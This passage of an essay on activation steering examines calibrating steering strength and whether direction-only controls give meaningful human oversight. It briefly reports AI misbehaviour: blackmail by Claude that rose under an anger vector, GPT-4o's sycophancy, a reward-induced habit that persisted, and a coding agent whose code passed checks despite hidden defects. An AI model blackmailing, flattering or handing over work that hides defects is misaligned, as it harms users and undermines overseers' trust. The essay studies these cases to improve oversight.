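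Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this idea inside a language model. Their steering vector at layer *k* is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i × (r(0) + … + r(k − 1)) + K_d × (r(k) − r(k − 1))

where the three constants K set the weight of each term. The error r(k) is the average activation of training prompts with the wanted property minus the average activation of training prompts without it. If we treat the errors as single numbers, and they are 4, 3 and 2 at three successive layers, constants of 1, 0.1 and 0.05 give 2 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 2.65 at the third.

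"Time" in this controller is therefore depth in the network. The sequential version steers the earlier layers first, then measures the gap that remains at the next one, so each vector corrects for the effects of those before it. But this all happens on training prompts, before anyone uses the model, and nobody scores the text it writes. The "overshoot" that the method reduces is a gap between average activations that closes and then reopens in the opposite direction. The method doesn't detect when the finished vectors have the opposite of the intended effect on a user's prompt.

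PID steering reduces toxic text. On 1,000 prompts, a classifier labeled 4.17% of Gemma2-2B's continuations toxic without steering and 0.51% with it. In Llama3-8B, the share fell from 5.80% to 0.72%. The next-best method, a sequential one without the integral and derivative terms, reached 0.68% in Gemma and 1.21% in Llama, though the difference in Gemma is within the variation between runs. With PID steering, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama. These tests measure how far toxicity can fall, so they provide no evidence that an operator could request, say, half the original amount. The operator must also choose three constants, and Nguyen and colleagues found suitable values by trying many.

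### Feedback on behavior

A robot experiment is a clearer example of feedback on the behavior itself. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. To make the arm move higher, they set a target of twice its initial height. At every time step, a PID controller compared the target with the measured height and adjusted the activations of ten neurons related to motion.

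Strong fixed steering reduced the robot's task success rate to as low as 1.8%, because it caused failures such as an arm that was always pushed upward hitting the top of a microwave. The PID controller kept the success rate at about 71%, close to that of the unsteered model. A second controller, trained with a reward for both steering and finishing the task, reached 73.9% when steering height and 76.1% when steering speed. Babu and colleagues still had to limit the steering strength to between 0 and 20, and they kept the PID controller's constants low because noise in the error signal can disrupt the derivative term.

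A program can measure an arm's height many times during one task. It can also measure the surprise of each token, so Mirostat can regulate surprise within a single reply. Flattery is harder to regulate because a judge needs at least part of a reply before it can score it. A program could regenerate a reply that misses the target, or adjust the next one, but in Cheng and colleagues' conversations about formality, many corrections overshot.

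### Strengths that vary by prompt or token

Since the same coefficient affects prompts so differently, it seems natural to choose a separate one for each. The simplest way is to try several strengths on every prompt and keep one that works. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* uses a trained predictor to suggest which strengths to try. The predictor achieved nearly the same success rate as trying every strength, and it took about half as much computation as working upward from the weakest until one succeeded.

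Other rules set the strength from the activations, without generating any trial replies. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a classifier at each layer to separate text with the unwanted behavior from neutral text. For every token, the classifier gives a probability *h* that the activation belongs to the unwanted kind, and the method computes

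new activation = (1 − h) × original + h × steered

A token with *h* = 0.9 gets 90% of the full push, and one with *h* = 0.05 gets 5%. The researchers contrast this method, DSAS, with two earlier ones, CAST and MERA. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, add a check on whether the prompt resembles the examples behind the steering direction. Their method, COBRAS, multiplies the strength by

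s = 1 / (1 + exp(2κ × cosine))

where the cosine measures how far the activation already points toward the wanted behavior, and the operator chooses κ. With κ = 2, a cosine of −0.5 gives 88% of the strength, and a cosine of 0.5 gives 12%. A fifth method, *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), gives each token the largest push that keeps its activation within the normal range for the wanted kind of text.

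| Method | What sets the strength |
|---|---|
| CAST | full strength if the activation is similar enough to a reference direction, otherwise none |
| MERA | distance from a classifier's boundary |
| DSAS | a classifier's probability that the token is of the unwanted kind |
| COBRAS | alignment with the wanted behavior, and similarity of the prompt to the training examples |
| In-Distribution Steering | the edge of the normal range for the wanted kind of text |

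These rules address side effects more than calibration. A company that wants to remove toxic language has good reason not to steer replies to cooking questions, but a fixed coefficient steers every reply. Each rule instead sets the strength from where an activation is, but none measures how much the finished reply changes. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that their classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning they match how often tokens are of the unwanted kind. This doesn't show that half the strength will remove half the toxicity.

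Steering every token may also be unnecessary. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. In four models and five tasks, steering this span, sometimes just one token, often kept much of the behavioral effect of steering every token while doing less damage to the model's other abilities. The length of the span is then another setting, and an operator who changes it will need a new curve for the coefficient.

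### Editing toward a target

Some methods let the operator choose where the activation ends up instead of how far to push it. COAST, which Zhu and Zhu use in their tests, rotates an activation until it has a chosen cosine with the steering direction, keeping its length unchanged. Herbster and colleagues' target rule moves a token to a chosen position within the range that honest text normally occupies. Such a target is more consistent than a fixed push because tokens that start in different places end at the same position. But the target is still set for the activation, not the behavior, and in the earlier experiments with angles, equal increases in the cosine had very unequal effects on behavior.

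To aim for a particular intensity of behavior, a program needs some way to predict the finished reply from the activations. Nguyen and colleagues summarize RE-Control, a method by Kong and colleagues in which a second network learns to estimate from the activations how well a reply will score, and the program adjusts the activations to raise that estimate. The same approach could aim for a middling score instead of the highest. Jin and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues on precise control of intensity through "targeted representation editing". Such a method's accuracy depends on its predictor, which an operator has to check against scored replies, as with a judge.

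### Choosing examples instead of settings

Rajendran (2026), in *The Steering Budget*, argues that operators often choose the wrong kind of control. He sorts a generator's outputs into categories, such as the subject of an image or the chemical elements in a crystal. The total variation in a property equals the variation within categories plus the variation between them. A setting that keeps the category fixed can use only the variation within categories. Someone who supplies examples and asks for more like them changes the mix of categories, and so can use the variation between them.

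Rajendran tested this on an image generator and a crystal generator. For crystals, the strongest setting within a category was to generate twelve candidates and keep the best. For images, it was a prompt in the form of numbers, which he optimized directly for the property. The last column shows how many times further the average moved when he chose the categories instead:

| Property | Share of variation between categories | Effect of choosing categories ÷ effect of the strongest setting |
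|---|---|---|
| Band gap (crystals) | 98% | 26 |
| Density (crystals) | 96% | 14 |
| Stability (crystals) | 57% | 4.8 |
| Animal content (images) | 72% | 2.9 |
| Vehicle content (images) | 57% | 3.0 |
| Aesthetic score (images) | 27% | 0.41 |
| Brightness (images) | 17% | 0.29 |

Settings worked better for brightness and aesthetic score, where most of the variation is within categories. Choosing categories also helped with combinations. When Rajendran asked for animals, 14.5% of the images strongly showed both an animal and a natural scene, compared with 66.5% when he drew every image from the single best category.

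The title's claim that "examples beat knobs" is broader than this evidence. In these experiments the examples mattered only through their categories, and choosing a category is itself a setting. Rajendran acknowledges that part of the argument is true by definition, because he counts any setting that moves outputs into another category as choosing examples. The winning prompts for brightness and aesthetic score did move outputs into another category. He didn't test language models, where an ordinary prompt can change the subject, tone and format at once. The table measures how far an average can move, not how accurately it can be set.

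Mixing two settings is a simple way to hit a target average. In the bisection example, flattery was 40% at a setting of 0 and 15% at a setting of 1. If the company used the setting of 1 in a random 40% of conversations and left the rest alone, average flattery would be 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%. This needs only two measurements, and it works however the curve bends between them. But 60% of conversations would stay the same, and the rest would change much more than the company wanted.

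## Does control over direction alone count as meaningful oversight?

An operator who keeps measuring and correcting can often reach a chosen amount of a behavior without knowing the control's strength in advance, but this doesn't settle whether the operator has meaningful oversight. Laws and ethical guidelines usually require an overseer to be able to influence an AI system and to know something about the consequences. A direction-only control supplies only part of that knowledge.

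### What an overseer needs

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and many governments wanted people to stay responsible for the use of lethal force, but it had no precise definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it and also applied them to civilian machines such as self-driving cars.

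Their tracking condition requires the system's behavior to depend on the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and on the relevant facts, so that different reasons or facts would have led to different behavior. An image classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow in the background may get every test picture right, but it fails this condition because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

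Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand both its capabilities and the "possible effects in the world" of using it, and also that others may hold them responsible. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then satisfies the condition, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

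Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. In their account, an effective overseer has four things:

- causal power, meaning the ability to change the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation, including "which effects will result from possible interventions"
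- self-control, meaning the ability to choose an action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person actually wants to reduce the risk

A pseudo-option, such as a stop button that doesn't work, doesn't count as causal power. Epistemic access requires overseers to know enough to achieve their objectives, but not to have perfect knowledge. How much they need to know depends on the context.

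*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act turns similar ideas into law. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and its context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The overseer must also be able to override the output or stop the system in a safe state.

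Article 14 does not apply yet. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A chatbot that flatters its users would not normally count as high-risk, but the same model could if an employer used it to choose whom to hire.

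### Applying the accounts to a direction-only control

A direction-only control usually gives the operator some influence over the model's behavior. But it can also do nothing, like a temperature setting that the model silently ignores or a steering vector that doesn't change responses to the prompts that matter. The operator has to test for this, because a control that does nothing looks the same on screen as one that works.

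Knowledge is the harder requirement, partly because it is unclear from the accounts how detailed it has to be. If an overseer must know which effects an intervention will have, knowing that flattery will fall might or might not be enough. Knowing the possible effects is a weaker requirement. An operator meets it by knowing that a setting could cut flattery by anything from 2 to 35 points, even without being able to predict the exact amount. Knowing only the direction isn't enough, because the worst outcome might be a chatbot that insults people.

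Tracking also requires some sensitivity to amount. Suppose one company has a mild reason to reduce flattery, because some users find it annoying. Another has a strong reason, because its users are often in distress and its chatbot endorses their worst impulses. If both companies lower a setting by what looks like a small amount, the one with the mild reason may get the larger cut. The setting reflects the direction of each company's reasons but not their strength. Each company can correct for this by measuring flattery after each change and adjusting the setting until the cut fits its reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators and interfaces as parts of the system, so the setting and the people who measure and adjust it could together satisfy the tracking condition, even if the setting alone doesn't.

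Tracing raises the problem of the programmers and the commander again. A developer may know that nobody has calibrated a warmth menu but assume that customers will test it, while the customers may assume that someone has already tested what "Less" does. The developer can fix this by publishing the response curve, or the customer can fix it by measuring the curve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult.

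Article 14 does not explicitly require an overseer to predict the size of an adjustment. It does require the overseer to understand the system's limitations, and a provider can disclose an unpredictable setting as one of them. A direction-only control would therefore probably comply, as long as the overseer could also monitor the result, override it and stop the system. This would depend on the risk, and courts will eventually have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

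### The permissive view

On the permissive view, oversight requires only that someone can push the system in the right direction, see what happens and stop it. None of the three accounts is quite this permissive, but there is a good argument for the view.

Much of ordinary management involves setting the direction of a change without controlling its size. A manager who tells a salesperson to be less pushy can't predict how many customers will notice, and may have to repeat the instruction or say that the salesperson has overcorrected. We would still call this supervision, since hardly any manager could meet a standard that required forecasting the effect within a stated error.

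Not knowing the outcome doesn't remove responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person can't predict the result but has knowingly chosen a random method, and so must accept that others will hold them accountable. An operator who knows a control is uncalibrated and uses it anyway is in a similar position.

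There is also some evidence that people can use a control without understanding its scale. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a steering slider for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The slider ran from −1 to 1 and changed the activation *a* of a chosen component to

a × (1 + m)

where *m* is the slider's position, so −1 removed the component's activation and 1 doubled it. One task involved images in which visible writing led the model to misidentify the object. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job toward one of lower status.

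All eight participants corrected both faults, though one fixed the writing problem on the fourth attempt without identifying the fault or the component responsible. Only one participant correctly understood the slider's scale. Most of the others thought the slider changed the model's weights or trained the model further.

This supports the permissive view, but the conditions were unusually easy. The interface showed the correct answer beside each image and updated the prediction immediately, so participants always knew whether a change had worked. They also had to correct only a few images, and the faults were obvious. Seven of the eight participants worked mainly by suppressing components. Suppression can go no further than complete removal, so they had less need to judge how much to apply.

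### The demanding view

On the demanding view, overseers can't properly answer for an effect if they can't foresee its size. Suppose an operator moves a setting from 1 to 2 rather than to 1.2. If they don't know how much either setting will change the model's behavior, they have chosen the direction of the change but not its size. Similarly, the company that wanted slightly less flattery and almost eliminated it chose to reduce flattery, but not by that much.

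Supporters can also point out that familiar cases of trial and error depend on what someone already knows. A doctor can raise a dose gradually from a low start because trials have established which doses are dangerous. A manager can rely on a salesperson to know roughly what "less pushy" means and to notice an overreaction. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a steering coefficient until someone has measured its response curve.

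Sterz and colleagues provide some of the premises for this view. They hold that overseers need to know what effects their interventions have, and that people are morally responsible only if they know enough about their situation. *Don't blame me* (2026) also discusses this connection between knowledge and responsibility. In its experiment, people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with a choice, and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and the drone's crash. But Sterz and colleagues explicitly reject requiring perfect knowledge, so they don't hold the demanding view in its general form.

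The coin toss shows that the view is too strong as a claim about blame. Responsibility can come from an earlier decision, as with a drunk driver who can no longer control the car but chose to drink before driving. OpenAI was likewise responsible for its sycophantic update to GPT-4o because it chose to release the model without testing for sycophancy.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of civil liability require only a simple causal connection, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention as well. A company might therefore have to pay for the harm done by an unpredictable setting even if none of its employees knew enough to be criminally responsible.

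The demanding view is much stronger as a claim about prevention. Finding someone to blame afterwards doesn't help the people an overshoot has harmed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about tracing, which is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes.

### The conditional view

The answer may depend on the task. All three accounts of oversight support this, though none discusses steering coefficients or prompts. Sterz and colleagues write that some contexts require more knowledge and causal power than others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a care robot to respond more to a user's distress than a shop robot would. Article 14 ties oversight to risk. *Don't blame me* adds that limited knowledge may matter less when oversight is meant to improve performance than when it is meant to prevent harm.

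Whether control over direction alone counts as meaningful oversight depends on how much the size of the effect matters. Three kinds of adjustment show where it starts to matter.

An operator who presses a stop button doesn't need to know how strongly it works, because the intended final state is known. The button still has to work, somebody has to press it in time, and stopping has to be safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in two places or in neither, which is one reason Article 14 refers to a "safe state". Stopping therefore supports the permissive view, but it isn't typical of direction-only controls, because lowering a coefficient halfway has no such known final state.

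When a behavior is harmful at any level, any reduction is an improvement in that respect. Suppose a chatbot sometimes insults its users. An operator who knows only that a change reduces insults can be confident that it helps, but can't say whether the chatbot is now safe to use. If the rate falls from 4% to 3%, users are still insulted in 30,000 of every million conversations. To decide whether to release the chatbot, the operator needs to know the remaining rate, though they can measure it after the change instead of predicting it.

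Although fewer insults are always better, side effects are the reason not to push as hard as possible. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering with prompting in two models and finds that no activation steering method achieved a stronger intended effect without more side effects overall. Adjustable strength was still useful for reaching strong effects. An operator who chooses steering for its adjustable strength may therefore get a stronger effect along with more unwanted changes elsewhere in the model's behavior.

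Too much caution or deference does harm, and so does too little. Suppose a health chatbot tells users to see a doctor in 20% of conversations, when the right share is 30%. The operator knows that the share should rise and has a setting that raises it. If the harm depends only on the distance from 30%, an increase helps if it is less than 20 points, twice the gap. A larger increase takes the chatbot past 40%, further from the right share than it started.

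Usually one kind of error is worse than the other. Let *g* be the gap, and let each point above the right share do *k* times as much harm as each point below it. An increase of *D* points that overshoots the target leaves harm of k(D − g), compared with *g* before the change. It is an improvement if

D < g × (1 + 1/k)

| Which error is worse | k | Largest increase that still helps | Highest acceptable share |
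|---|---|---|---|
| Too little caution, by four times | 0.25 | 50 points | 70% |
| Neither | 1 | 20 points | 40% |
| Too much caution, by four times | 4 | 12.5 points | 32.5% |

The operator therefore needs an upper limit on the effect. The limit depends on which mistake they fear more, and it shrinks as the chatbot improves. Once the share has reached 28%, the gap is 2 points, so if both mistakes are equally harmful, an increase of more than 4 points makes things worse. After two successful corrections, moving the setting the same distance a third time may do harm.

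No single level of deference is correct, because a model should agree with users who are right and disagree with those who are wrong. Reducing agreement can make the model less likely to accept false claims but more likely to reject true ones. Buchan's vector against sycophancy, for example, also reduced agreement with plain facts. The operator then has to measure the model's responses to true and false claims separately, and may find that neither increasing nor decreasing agreement is right.

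### When direction is enough

From these cases, we can derive four conditions for responsibly using a direction-only control without predicting the size of its effect. The conditions cover both the control and how the operator uses it, so a steering vector could meet them in one product and fail them in another.

The response must be monotone, meaning that within the range the operator uses, raising the setting always increases the behavior or always decreases it. Otherwise a correction can make the error worse, whether the operator uses bisection or just adjusts and looks again. The anger vector in Claude fails this condition because it increased blackmail only at moderate strengths. The average response has to be monotone if the operator is responsible for an overall rate, and the response on individual prompts has to be monotone too if they must protect each user.

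*The operator has a valid and timely measurement.* A valid measurement tracks the behavior that matters, and a timely one arrives before much harm has accumulated. A rough estimate of the cost of delay is

extra harmful replies = increase in the harmful rate × replies per day × days until someone notices

If a model sends 100,000 replies a day and an overshoot makes another 5% of them harmful, that adds 10,000 harmful replies in two days. Testing a setting on held-out prompts before release prevents most of this harm if the prompts resemble real use. Developers can more easily overlook whether the test measures the right behavior, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

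*From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes steering as a reversible way to modify behavior. Setting the coefficient back to zero does restore the model's original behavior, but it doesn't recall an email that an agent has sent or undo advice that a user has followed. Training is even less reversible. For example, the goblin habit in OpenAI's models persisted after the reward that had encouraged it was removed.

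If some errors can't be undone, control over direction alone isn't enough, because the operator needs to know in advance that a step is too small to cause them. That requires knowing at least an upper limit on the step's magnitude. Operators can sometimes avoid this requirement by restricting the situation the model acts in instead of the model itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars their own lanes if they can't interact safely with cyclists. Similarly, a company could let a newly steered agent draft emails but not send them.

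For control over direction to count as meaningful oversight, the operator has to know which other behaviors it affects and accept those changes. Ordinary test scores are weak evidence that the side effects are tolerable. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports that a fixed steering setting can satisfy every benchmark chosen to protect a model's abilities and still damage abilities those benchmarks don't test. Three of the eight participants in the slider study worried about such effects despite having no prior experience of steering. One of them suggested adding an overall score so that users could judge whether fixing one error was worth its effects elsewhere.

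*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists similar requirements for effective oversight in general: detectable errors, an overseer able to identify them, and available interventions that work. The four conditions apply these requirements to someone adjusting a setting of unknown strength.

The company that wants its chatbot to flatter ordinary users slightly less could probably meet all four. It can test several settings before release, check other behaviors, and easily reverse the change. For users in a mental-health crisis, reducing flattery too much or too little may have irreversible consequences. The company would need a calibrated control for those conversations, or some other safeguard.

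Even with a suitable control, oversight requires a suitable person to use it. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the four conditions mostly concern causal power and knowledge, so the person also needs self-control and fitting intentions. A manager whose bonus depends on how long people chat may have an excellent control over flattery but no wish to use it. Sterz and colleagues describe the same kind of role conflict in an HR manager who must guard against unfair hiring while also picking the best candidates.

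### False assurance

A control can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He concludes that most research shows people can't reliably perform the oversight tasks these policies assign them. He argues that the policies therefore create "a false sense of security", which helps governments justify flawed algorithms and lets vendors and agencies shift blame to low-level staff.

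A slider labeled "caution" could have the same effect. It suggests that somebody has decided how cautious the system should be, and if the system causes harm, the person who set the slider is easy to blame, even though they may never have had the information needed to set it well. Seeing the system respond to the slider can make this worse, because the response shows that the control works but not whether the amount is right or what else has changed. *From Weights to Activations* warns that steering can give "a misleading sense of understanding or control".

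Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. His evidence therefore doesn't directly test oversight by an operator who adjusts a setting. The operator has more time and can look at many results together, which should make some errors easier to catch.

Newer evidence suggests that people still miss errors that cause no visible failure. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes passed the automatic checks despite a hidden defect. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't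 have revealed the defect, and others misinterpreted evidence of it.

The side effects of a control are often hard to notice. Someone who lowers flattery and reads a few replies will notice if the text becomes incoherent, but probably not if the chatbot has become slightly less willing to confirm true statements. Using the control actively doesn't guarantee that they will notice, either. In interviews before the experiment, AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues that they could keep prompting and approving an agent's work without thinking much about its content. An operator could likewise keep adjusting a slider without ever checking the behavior that matters.

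These results may not apply to professional operators. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical studies use controlled and mostly artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. None of the experiments above measured whether an uncalibrated slider makes people overconfident, though participants in the slider study showed some caution. Five of the eight acknowledged unprompted that there were limits to what their tests had shown, and one said the method would be too uncertain for medical use.

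One reply is that an imperfect control with monitoring is better than none. If a company is going to run a chatbot anyway, someone who can reduce its flattery, check the result and switch it off can prevent some harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats human oversight as one layer of risk management that can't address every risk, and a layer can be useful without being sufficient. Green also doesn't want governments to simply abandon human oversight, because they would then depend on the algorithm alone.

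The reply assumes that the control doesn't affect who uses the system. Suppose a system causes 10 serious errors a year at each of 100 sites, and a control with monitoring reduces this to 6. The total falls from 1,000 to 600. But if the control reassures buyers and the system spreads to 200 sites, the total rises to 1,200. The benefit disappears at about 167 sites, unless the system replaces something worse at the additional ones. An imperfect control is clearly better than none for a system already in use, but it is a poor reason to deploy a system that would otherwise be too risky.

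Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it should have to justify the choice in writing, show that the proposed human oversight works, and get public review and approval. For a steering slider or a caution setting, the evidence that oversight works could come from a trial in which operators receive a model with the wrong amount of a behavior and have to correct it. Unlike the participants in the slider study, they would not see the right answer on the screen. The trial would measure how often they brought the behavior into the acceptable range, how long they took, and how many planted side effects they missed.
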